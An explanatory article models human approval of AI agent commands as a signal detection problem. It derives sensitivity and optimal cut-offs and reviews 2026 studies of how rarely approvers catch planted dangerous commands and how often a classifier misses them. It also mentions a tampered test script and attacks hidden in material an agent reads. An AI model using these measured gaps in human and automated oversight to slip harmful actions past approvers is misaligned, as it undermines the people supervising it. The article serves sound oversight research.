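# Human approval of AI agent actions as a signal detection problem

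## What does an approver decide, and how does signal detection theory describe it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Before some of these actions, many agents stop and show an approval prompt, which asks a person, called the approver, to approve or deny the next step. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study of these checkpoints, describes them as the usual safety measure across the software frameworks for building agents. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, can measure how well approvers judge these requests. It gives separate measures of how well an approver can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily the approver denies requests.

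### A prompt from a coding agent

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows an ordinary approval prompt. The heading is "Bash command", and Bash is the language the agent uses to give the computer instructions. The prompt contains a short description, "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and the line "This command requires approval". The question "Do you want to proceed?" follows, with four possible answers.

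| Answer | What follows |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs, this once. |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | The command runs, and Claude Code saves a rule that lets commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and from then on an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the person. |
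| No | The command does not run. If the approver adds a comment, the agent receives it as the reason and carries on; without a comment, the agent stops. |

Three of the four answers approve the command, and two of those also determine what happens to later commands. Whichever answer the approver gives, the command on the screen either runs or does not. An approver can attach a comment to a Yes, but Claude Code runs the command before passing the comment on, so "yes, but leave the database alone" approves the command, and the warning comes too late to affect it.

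An approval prompt shows the approver a command, but not necessarily what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". That script nearly always tests the code, but somebody could have altered it to delete files or upload private ones. A careful approver could open the file and check. Most of the time, people will rely on less certain signs, such as whether they know the project, whether the command fits the task, and whether the agent has behaved sensibly so far. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users also have to pursue a goal with the agent while judging whether its steps are accurate and safe and what they might lead to.

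How often such prompts appear depends on the product's settings. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) came out in March, the default was to ask before every file write and every Bash command. Since 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans have started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. The `npm test` prompt therefore appears mainly in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. Even there, commands that only read files mostly run without a prompt, so the approver sees only a selected subset of the agent's actions.

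### The four outcomes

If we call a request harmful when it should be denied and harmless otherwise, the approver's answer has one of four results.

| | Approver denies | Approver approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Hit: the harm does not happen | Miss: the harmful action goes ahead |
| **Harmless request** | False alarm: useful work stops for nothing | Correct approval: useful work goes on |

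In the theory's terms, the harmful request is the signal and denying it is the "yes" response, even though the approver clicks No. Textbooks call the bottom right-hand cell a "correct rejection", because the observer correctly rejects the idea that a signal is present. For an approver, this cell means approving a harmless request, so "correct approval" is a clearer name.

Two rates summarize the table. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the approver denies. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that the approver denies. The miss rate is 1 − H, and the rate of correct approvals is 1 − F. Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends directly on how common harmful requests are. Calculating them requires someone to sort the requests into harmful and harmless, which can be difficult. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately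 about the riskiness of 125 agent actions.

### Where the theory came from

Radar engineers had a version of this problem, because a receiver picks up random electrical noise along with any echo from an aircraft, and a faint echo can look much like a burst of noise. *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) describes how detection theory helped engineers develop radar between 1938 and 1945. Engineers cared about the ratio of the signal's strength to the random variation of the noise, because it determines how well any receiver can distinguish the two.

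Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the mathematics of signal detection theory in 1954. That same year, Tanner and Swets applied it to human vision, in experiments where a person says whether a faint stimulus is present. Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the classic text. Psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. The psychologists could build on Gustav Fechner's 1860 proposal that a sensation is a kind of noisy measurement, so that the same weight feels a little heavier on one lift than on the next (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). If so, a mistake need not be a guess, because a person who picks the wrong weight as the heavier may really have felt it as heavier. Similarly, an approver who lets a harmful command through may have read it and thought it looked fine.

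The theory later spread to medical diagnosis and baggage screening. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) used it to model people who work alongside automated classifiers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI, arguing that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. Two works from 2026 define a hit in ways that apply directly to approval prompts. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a hit is a person's correction of an error in AI-assisted work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, study language models that audit other models' work, and they count the rejection of a flawed answer as a hit.

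### Two curves and a cut-off

An approver reading a prompt may notice several cues, such as an unfamiliar web address, a command that deletes things, or a description that does not quite match the command below it. Signal detection theory represents these cues together as one number, the strength of the evidence of harm, though the approver need not be aware of any number. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who hears what might be footsteps, sees what might be an outline, and combines these cues into a stronger or weaker impression that somebody is there.

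This number varies from one request to the next, even among requests of the same kind. A harmless request can look alarming, such as a long command full of deletions that only clears out temporary files, and a harmful one can look routine, such as `npm test` with an altered script behind it. The approver also varies, and may read a command closely in the morning but skim the same command in the afternoon. Under the model's assumptions, the evidence from many harmless requests forms a bell curve. The evidence from harmful requests forms a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right because those requests look worse on average. Where the curves overlap, the approver cannot sort every request correctly, however hard they try.

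The approver then decides how much evidence is enough to deny a request. This amount is a cut-off on the line, and the approver denies every request whose evidence lies above it. To the right of the cut-off, the area under the harmful curve is the hit rate, and the area under the harmless curve is the false-alarm rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes airport screeners in the same terms, with a threat in the bag as the signal.

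The same cut-off applies to both curves, because the approver doesn't know in advance which requests are harmful and so can't be stricter with those. An approver who denies more readily, and changes nothing else, will block more harmful requests but also more useful work.

### Sensitivity and criterion

To turn the picture into formulas, put the centre of the harmless curve at 0 and measure distances in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The centre of the harmful curve then lies at some distance d′ ("d prime") to the right. Call the position of the cut-off k. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value x. The two rates are

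F = Φ(−k)

H = Φ(d′ − k)

In practice, a researcher counts denials to get H and F, then works back to the positions of the curves and the cut-off. This uses the function z, the inverse of Φ, which takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion lies. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function built in, as NORM.S.INV in Excel.

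Applying z to both rates gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtract the first equation from the second and k drops out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The approver's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and H equals F. The approver then denies harmful and harmless requests equally often, and does no better than chance at telling them apart, whatever the overall denial rate.

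The criterion, c, gives the position of the cut-off relative to the point midway between the curves. The midpoint lies at d′/2, so c = k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

When c = 0, the approver leans towards neither approving nor denying. An approver with a positive c needs more evidence before denying and so leans towards approving, while one with a negative c leans towards denying.

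Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative" because the observer is slow to say yes. An approver who is conservative in this sense is slow to *deny*, and approves requests that a more suspicious colleague would stop. Some authors, including Landy, use the letter c for the cut-off itself, measured from the centre of the noise curve. Subtracting d′/2 from Landy's value gives the c defined above.

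The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. An approver who denied all ten harmful requests in a test would appear to have infinite sensitivity, when ten requests were just too few to catch a mistake. A common remedy, described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of harmful requests, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same adjustment applies to the false-alarm rate.

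### Two approvers with the same sensitivity

Take an approver who denies 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. Since z(80%) = 0.84 and z(20%) = −0.84,

d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68

c = −½(0.84 − 0.84) = 0

A balanced approver sets the cut-off midway between the curves and is wrong about harmful requests as often as about harmless ones.

A second person, the lenient approver, denies only 50% of harmful requests, but also only 4.6% of harmless ones. Here z(50%) = 0 and z(4.6%) = −1.68, so

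d′ = 0 − (−1.68) = 1.68

c = −½(0 − 1.68) = 0.84

The lenient approver misses half of the harmful requests and the balanced approver misses a fifth, but in the model both are equally able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They differ only in where they put the cut-off. The lenient approver's is 0.84 standard deviations further to the right, at the centre of the harmful curve, so half of the harmful requests fall below it. Training the lenient approver to recognise dangerous commands would therefore address the wrong problem if the aim were to match the balanced approver's hit rate. Lowering the cut-off would achieve that, but the approver would then deny about four times as many harmless requests.

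A d′ of 1.68 is easier to understand as a score on a different task, in which the approver sees one harmful and one harmless request side by side and has to pick the harmful one. The approver picks whichever looks worse, so no cut-off is involved. Wichchukit and O'Mahony give the expected scores for this kind of comparison as 76% correct at a d′ of 1, 92% at 2 and 98% at 3. At 1.68 the expected score is about 88%, for both the balanced and the lenient approver.

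### The ROC curve

The two approvers are two points on one curve. Hold d′ at 1.68, slide the cut-off from one end of the line to the other, and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each position. The result is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Four positions of the cut-off give these points:

| Criterion c | False-alarm rate F | Hit rate H |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 0.6% | 20% |
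| 0.84 (lenient approver) | 4.6% | 50% |
| 0 (balanced approver) | 20% | 80% |
| −0.84 | 50% | 95.4% |

The curve starts where the approver denies nothing and both rates are zero, and ends where the approver denies everything and both rates are 100%. In between it bows upwards, so each extra hit comes with more blocked harmless requests than the one before. Moving from c = 0.84 to c = 0 catches 30 more of every hundred harmful requests and blocks about 15 more of every hundred harmless ones. The next step of the same size, to c = −0.84, catches only 15 more and blocks 30 more. The best point on the curve for an approver depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

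A change in sensitivity moves the approver to another curve. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe a taster picking out slightly rancid food samples, who scores 68% hits and 30% false alarms, a d′ of about 1. If the experimenter makes the taster more willing to report rancidity, hits and false alarms rise together along the same curve. If the samples become more rancid, hits can rise to 80% while false alarms stay at 30%, which raises d′ to about 1.4. Similarly, a clearer display of what a command will do might increase an approver's sensitivity, while a stern reminder to be careful might only move the approver along the same curve.

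A curve that is higher at every point means the approver has more sensitivity, and a straight diagonal from corner to corner means the approver has none. The area under the curve summarizes sensitivity in a single number. Landy proves that this area equals the expected score in the side-by-side task, so it is also about 88% for the balanced and lenient approvers.

### Why accuracy and approval rates are not enough

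Most people asked to rate an approver would start with the percentage of right answers. Give the balanced and lenient approvers 1,000 requests each, of which 10 are harmful, and the model predicts the following, to the nearest whole request:

| | Balanced approver | Lenient approver |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests denied | 8 | 5 |
| Harmful requests approved | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless requests denied | 198 | 46 |
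| Harmless requests approved | 792 | 944 |
| Right answers | 80% | 95% |
| Requests approved | 79% | 95% |

The lenient approver lets through more than twice as much harm, yet scores 15 points higher. Someone who approved all thousand requests without reading them would score 99%. If half of the requests were harmful, the balanced approver would still score 80%, but the lenient one would drop to 73%. Their order reverses because the mix of requests has changed, while each approver's sensitivity and criterion have stayed the same.

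If about a third of the requests are harmful, both approvers get 80% right, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. Adding the approval rate does not always help. An approver who gets 80% right and approves 80% of requests could be the balanced one in a session with almost no harmful requests, or the lenient one in a session where a third of the requests were harmful.

Research on how people work with AI has relied heavily on such measures. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and rates of agreement with an AI system don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence its users require. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of tests of AI overseers, because an overseer that rejects more flawed work may be better at spotting flaws or may just reject more work of every kind.

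The figure that companies can most easily collect is cruder than accuracy, since it requires no knowledge of which requests were harmful. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes so high a rate as a sign that many of them click through by reflex, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The reading may well be right, but the 97% cannot establish it. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, then

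share denied = p × H + (1 − p) × F

which is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 prompts are harmful. A 97% approval rate leaves 300 denials to distribute among the harmful and harmless requests, and very different approvers could have produced them:

| Harmful requests denied (of 100) | Harmless requests denied (of 9,900) | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
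| 3 | 297 | 3% | 3.0% | 0 |
| 50 | 250 | 50% | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 90 | 210 | 90% | 2.1% | 3.31 |

The approver in the top row denies requests at random, while the one in the bottom row is excellent. If 3% of the requests were harmful instead of 1%, a perfect approver, who stopped every harmful request and no others, would also approve 97%. To tell these approvers apart, someone has to know in advance which requests are harmful, for instance by planting them.

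## Where should an approver draw the line between approving and denying?

The balanced approver (80% hits, 20% false alarms) may do better or worse than the lenient one (50% hits, 4.6% false alarms), depending on how often requests are harmful and how serious each kind of mistake is. Once those are fixed, each level of sensitivity has one best cut-off.

### The best cut-off

The calculation starts with a price for each of the four outcomes.

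| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The base rate, the share of prompts that are harmful |
| V_H | The value of a hit |
| C_M | The cost of a miss |
| V_CR | The value of a correct approval (CR stands for the textbook name, "correct rejection") |
| C_FA | The cost of a false alarm |

The values and costs are zero or positive, in any unit they all share, such as money or minutes. If denying a harmful command leaves things as they were, V_H is 0 and the damage the command would have done belongs only in C_M, because entering it under both would count it twice.

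Suppose an approver has read a prompt and puts the chance that the request is harmful at q. The average results of the two answers are

denying: q × V_H − (1 − q) × C_FA

approving: (1 − q) × V_CR − q × C_M

Denying gives the better result when

q/(1 − q) > (V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)

The left-hand side is the odds that the request is harmful. Before the approver looks at the prompt, those odds are p/(1 − p). The evidence in the prompt then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often evidence of that strength comes from a harmful request than from a harmless one. (This is Bayes' rule. On the two bell curves, the likelihood ratio is the height of the harmful curve divided by the height of the harmless one.) Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule: deny when the likelihood ratio exceeds

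β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies the same formula to people who check AI-assisted work and describes over-reliance on AI as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

To turn β* ("beta star") into a position on the line, take the ratio of the heights of the two curves. At a distance c to the right of the midpoint between them, the ratio is e^(d′ × c). Setting this equal to β* and taking natural logarithms gives the best criterion:

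c* = ln β*/d′

When β* is 1, the best cut-off is at the midpoint, where the balanced approver has it. Rarer harm raises β* and moves the cut-off towards approving, while more serious misses lower β* and move the cut-off towards denying. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* notes that the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. Because of the division by d′, a less sensitive approver should use a more extreme cut-off. When the curves are close together, the likelihood ratio changes slowly along the line, so it reaches β* further from the midpoint.

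### One harmful request in a thousand

Take a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss that costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss 100, and give right answers no value either way. Then

β* = 999 × (1/100) = 9.99, and ln β* = 2.30

The odds of harm start at 1 to 999, and denying breaks even at 1 to 100, so the evidence has to raise the odds about tenfold before a denial pays. How often that happens depends on d′:

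| d′ | Best criterion c* | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F | Gain per prompt over always approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 3.6% | 0.25% | 0.001 units |
| 2 | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 0.028 units |
| 3 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 0.065 units |

The approver in the top row lets through more than 96% of harmful requests, yet no approver with the same sensitivity could do better. Catching 77% of harmful requests would require denying about 39% of harmless ones. Over 100,000 prompts, that would prevent about 7,700 units of harm but block about 39,000 units of work.

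So an approver with a low catch rate may be making the best decisions that weak evidence allows, and isn't necessarily careless. The approver may still be to blame for the weak evidence, for example if they never opened the file that shows what `npm test` runs. But that is a failure of sensitivity, and telling them to deny more often won't fix it.

Even the approver with a d′ of 3 is usually wrong when denying. In 100,000 prompts, this person stops 77 harmful requests and about 1,170 harmless ones, or 15 mistaken denials for each correct one. The denials are still worthwhile because each miss is as bad as 100 mistaken denials. An agent's user who sees only the mistaken denials could easily conclude, wrongly, that the approver should deny less often.

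The best cut-off depends heavily on the base rate of harmful requests. If 1 request in 100 is harmful and the penalties for errors stay the same, β* is 0.99, and the cut-off used by the balanced approver, whose d′ is 1.68, is almost exactly right. At 1 in 1,000, the same cut-off does 0.12 units per prompt worse than approving everything unread. The lenient approver does 0.004 units better than approving everything, though the best cut-off for a d′ of 1.68 would do 0.016 better.

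The reasoning so far assumes that costs are fixed. *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory*, by Biegler and Brandtzæg, cites a result by Trimmer and colleagues that when payoffs change from trial to trial, the best bias may even be in the opposite direction. The cost of blocking a command changes too, for instance in the hour before a deadline, so an approver's best criterion is unlikely to stay the same all day.

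### When is a prompt worth showing?

The last column of the table comes from

gain = p × H × (V_H + C_M) − (1 − p) × F × (V_CR + C_FA)

The gain is how much the approver's judgement improves on letting the agent proceed, not counting the time the approver spends on the prompt. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, a miss wastes a little over eight hours. The prompt is then worth 0.3 seconds of the approver's time at a d′ of 1, and about 20 seconds at a d′ of 3. Even a perfect approver, who would gain 0.1 units, could justify only 30 seconds. Nobody can read a command in 0.3 seconds, so on these figures an approver with a d′ of 1 shouldn't see the prompt.

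If the base rate rises to 1 in 100, the same weak approver gains about 0.39 units, which is worth nearly two minutes. A prompt is most valuable when the odds of harm are already close to the break-even point, because moderate evidence can then change the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes a similar rule for human review in general, ranking cases by how much the reviewer's likely response would improve the decision under the current rewards. It treats ranking by the model's uncertainty as a rival policy. For example, an agent could be very unsure about a harmless choice of file name, but a person's view would be worth almost nothing.

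Product designers often use rules of thumb instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always asking before irreversible actions, such as deleting files or making purchases, and giving more scrutiny to actions that are new in the context. In the formula, irreversibility raises C_M and novelty probably raises p. These rules are sensible guides to the harm at stake, but they don't account for whether the approver can judge the action.

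*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has the same gap in a more formal model. If errors do not spread from one unreviewed action to the next, the best policy in the model is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and to review none otherwise. If errors do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. However, the model counts no harm from reviewed actions, so it in effect assumes a perfect approver. In the worked example above, an unreviewed action has an expected harm of 0.1 units. After accounting for false alarms, the approver with a d′ of 3 recovers 65% of that and the approver with a d′ of 1 recovers 1%. Comparing the review cost with the full 0.1 would therefore produce many prompts for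 approvers whose reviews recover little of the harm.

Each question to a human interrupts them, takes time to answer, and delays the task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) count these effects separately in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, which studies agents that ask a shared human for missing information. They prove that no ranking that scores each agent on its own can be optimal, because answering one question delays all the others. An approval prompt that is worth 20 seconds when no other agents are waiting may not be worth it when four are. *Oversight Has a Capacity* adds that each prompt also tires the approver, so in its model, safety is highest when agents ask about only some actions.

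Experiments with clarifying questions suggest that the first few prompts provide most of the benefit. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by 73%, 52% and 36% respectively, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their total reward. But the agents earned much of that reward without asking anything. The limits preserved 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that asking added. Questions beyond the third added 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average, so a three-question limit helps users who value a unit of their attention at more than 1.8 points and hurts the rest. The agents were requesting information, not permission, and the trade-off between reward and attention could be quite different for approval prompts.

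### Do people move the line far enough?

People shift their criterion in the direction that base rates and payoffs require, but usually not far enough. Human-factors researchers call this "sluggish beta", and many psychologists call it conservatism. In the visual detection task of *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, for example, observers could earn more by favouring the more likely or better-paid of two locations, but they spread their answers too evenly between the two.

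Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, measured the shortfall in an online experiment with 319 people. Two squares appeared for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and participants chose the fuller one. On some trials, a cue beforehand told them that one side was three times as likely to be right. On others, both sides were equally likely but a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. Both cues call for a β* of 3. There is no harmful request here, so the criterion just measures the lean towards one side. For cues favouring the left, the medians were as follows:

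| Cue shown before the squares | Actual criterion | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| One side three times as likely | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| One side worth three times as much | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Participants shifted their criterion about three quarters of the way to the optimum for the base rate, but little more than a quarter of the way for the payoff. The base-rate shortfall is much less convincing than the payoff shortfall, because the favoured side was in fact correct on 66% of trials. Those are odds of about two to one, for which the best criterion would have been about 0.48. The stated odds are still the fairer standard, since participants received no feedback from which to learn the actual odds.

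The difference matters for approvers because rare harm raises ln β* and severe misses lower it. In the worked example, the base rate adds 6.91 and the relative severity of a miss subtracts 4.61, leaving 2.30. An approver who responded too weakly only to the base rate would deny too often. But if an approver responded to each in the proportions that Zheng and colleagues found, the two parts would shrink to about 5.27 and 1.27, leaving 4.00, and the approver would be too lenient. At a d′ of 3, the hit rate would fall from 77% to 57%. This is a long extrapolation, from threefold differences between dots to a thousandfold rarity of harm, and it may not hold. Still, it shows that we can't predict which way an approver will err just from knowing that people adjust too little. Direct measurements of the criterion at low base rates are a better guide, and are covered in the section on rare harmful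 requests.

It is unclear why people fall short. They may misjudge the probabilities, or they may use a poor decision rule such as probability matching, which means choosing each answer about as often as it is right. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compared a task in which people chose between two categories with one in which they set the cut-off directly. People were more conservative when choosing between categories. Misjudged probabilities should have affected both tasks equally, so they are unlikely to be the full explanation.

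*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* reviews another possibility, that people place the criterion somewhere between the typical item of one kind and the typical item of the other. An approver who did this could never reach the best cut-off for a d′ of 1 in the worked example, because that cut-off is 2.8 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve, far beyond the centre of the harmful one.

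### Judging an email and acting on it

Email users face a decision much like an approver's. Most messages are safe, a few are phishing (fraudulent messages that try to obtain passwords or install malicious software), and clicking the link amounts to approval. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) used signal detection theory to study how people decide whether an email is phishing and how they decide what to do with it, two decisions that security tests tend to combine.

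Their first experiment had 152 participants, recruited online and paid $5 each. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) reanalysed the data and describe the set-up in *Better Beware*. After seeing a cartoon about how to spot phishing, participants checked email for a fictional office worker. They saw 38 emails, half of them phishing, plus two attention checks. For each email they answered "Is this a phishing e-mail?" and "What would you do if you received this e-mail?", with options that included clicking the link, replying, deleting the message and reporting it as spam. They also rated their confidence and how bad the consequences of falling for the email would be. The researchers varied the order of the two questions and whether participants learned the proportion of phishing emails. In a second experiment, they varied which of the two tasks people performed.

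On average, participants identified just over half of the phishing emails but left about three quarters of the phishing links unclicked, according to *Gone phishin'* (2016), a news release about the study. If not clicking counts as a denial, the hit rate was roughly 20 percentage points higher for actions than for judgements. The formula implies that there should be some gap of this kind. When half of the emails are phishing and the answer has no consequences, someone who wants to label as many as possible correctly should use a β* of 1. Deciding whether to click does have consequences, and since falling for a fraud is usually worse than ignoring a genuine message, β* should be lower. But people also ignore links in dull emails, so not every unclicked link reflects suspicion.

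Participants who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, as the formula requires. More confident participants were more willing to do so. This is worrying because the 2019 analysis found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy and that people were consistently overconfident about phishing emails. Telling participants the base rate did not detectably change their performance, although anyone who had assumed an ordinary inbox should have become much more suspicious on learning that half of the emails were fraudulent. This could be sluggish beta again, but people in a study about phishing may already have expected many phishing emails.

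These measurements may not carry over well to real life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the task to people whose home computers already ran monitoring software for research. Participants' detection ability was similar, but it was unrelated to whether their computers had malicious files or had visited malicious addresses.

*Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018), a cost-benefit analysis, suggests that correcting people's response bias would bring a greater net benefit than improving their sensitivity. That can only be true of people whose cut-off is some way from the best one. It is plausible for email users who click too readily. But for the balanced approver facing 1 harmful request in 1,000, more caution would worsen an already bad result, so the advice should not be applied to approval prompts without measuring where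 approvers now set their cut-off.

### Whose costs count?

The formula needs a value for C_M, and a miss often harms someone other than the approver, though so far we have treated them as the same person. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong address harms the customers, while the approver is the one who loses time by stopping to check. In 2019, Canfield and colleagues made a similar point about phishing, that people who underestimate the threat also expose those connected to them.

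Suppose the approver bears, or thinks about, only a tenth of the cost of a miss. In the worked example, C_M falls from 100 to 10, and β* rises from about 10 to about 100. An approver with a d′ of 3 who follows the formula will then catch 49% of harmful requests instead of 77%, while false alarms drop from 1.2% to 0.12%. An approver with a d′ of 1 will approve almost everything. Both can recognise harm as well as before, and both are deciding correctly given the costs they count.

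An employer can correct part of this by setting the costs itself, since it pays for both the delays and the breaches. Its view of the risk will also differ from any one employee's. *Many phish in the C* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2022) points out that the chances of a breach accumulate over all the phishing emails that reach an organisation's staff, and that attackers use one compromised person as a stepping stone to others. The chances accumulate over prompts in the same way. In the worked example, even the best cut-off at a d′ of 3 leaves about a 90% chance of at least one miss over 10,000 prompts. Each employee may go years without seeing one, and reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

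An employer's accounts still leave out people beyond the company, such as the customers whose addresses leak. If the aim is the best result for everyone affected, C_M should include all of their loss, and C_FA should include the delay to anyone waiting for the work. But enough convenience for the user can then outweigh a harm to a stranger who never agreed to it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a similar sum of benefits and costs for agents that act unprompted, but it does not treat authorisation as just another cost, because a large enough benefit would then override it. On this view, some actions need permission however small their expected harm, and the formula should apply only to the remaining choices. The gain per prompt is then the wrong test for whether to show a prompt about, say, sending someone's medical records, because that prompt is there to establish who has the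 right to decide and does not make the person who answers any better at spotting a harmful request.

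## How often do people catch harmful agent actions?

Three studies from August 2026 measured how often people denied harmful requests planted among harmless ones. Anthropic inserted dangerous commands into a coding study. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed a browser game about approving commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an assistant through a simulated day.

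People denied 14% of harmful requests in the coding study and about 66% in the game. In Yan's experiment, they denied 60% when every action needed approval. These figures don't show which group was most perceptive, because the studies also differed in how common harmful requests were, what people expected and the consequences they faced for mistakes. Only Yan reports enough information to calculate a false-alarm rate.

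### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

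Of the 1,053 testers, 143 denied the command, a hit rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The rate was higher early in a session than late, as the section on long runs of prompts describes. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers denied.

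| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester denied** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every command to pass both the testers and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. Testers denied 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

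Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate applies to the group and doesn't show how often any one person catches such commands. About one tester in seven may have read every prompt carefully while the others read none, or all of them may have read about one prompt in seven. An employer would have more reason to choose approvers carefully in the first case, and to show each approver fewer prompts in the second.

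Anthropic tested its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. He also notes that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of what Anthropic reports in the same article about attacks hidden in material an agent reads.

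The testers had little reason to be careful, because nothing of theirs was at risk and investigating a command would have delayed their work. Under the formula for the best cut-off, someone who loses almost nothing from a miss should approve almost everything, so the same people might have denied more commands on their own projects. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful than usual, and the study can't separate these effects.

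Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so their sensitivity is unknown. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is sound if a careful reviewer does far better than the average tester, but the study did not examine whether this is true.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code deny about 3% of the permission prompts they see. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts, which means they denied about 7%. Neither article explains the drop. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable actions, or Anthropic may have counted different users.

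Approval rates can also be this high when an AI reviews the actions instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a second AI agent answers approval requests that would otherwise go to a person. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 would have triggered such a request, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of those (99%).

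Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, a much higher rate than for commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, which may be part of the explanation, but the rates would differ even if people read plans and commands equally closely. A plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous, so good reasons to reject one are more common. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not yet started and can revise it. Both differences lower β*, so an approver who followed the formula would reject a larger share of plans than of commands.

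### A rough estimate of sensitivity and criterion

Combining the testers' hit rate with the field denial rate gives a first idea of the two quantities. Because most real prompts are probably harmless, the 3% of prompts that users deny can stand in for the false-alarm rate. Then z(13.6%) = −1.10 and z(3%) = −1.88, so

d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

c = −½(−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

On these figures, people can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones a little, and they lean heavily towards approving.

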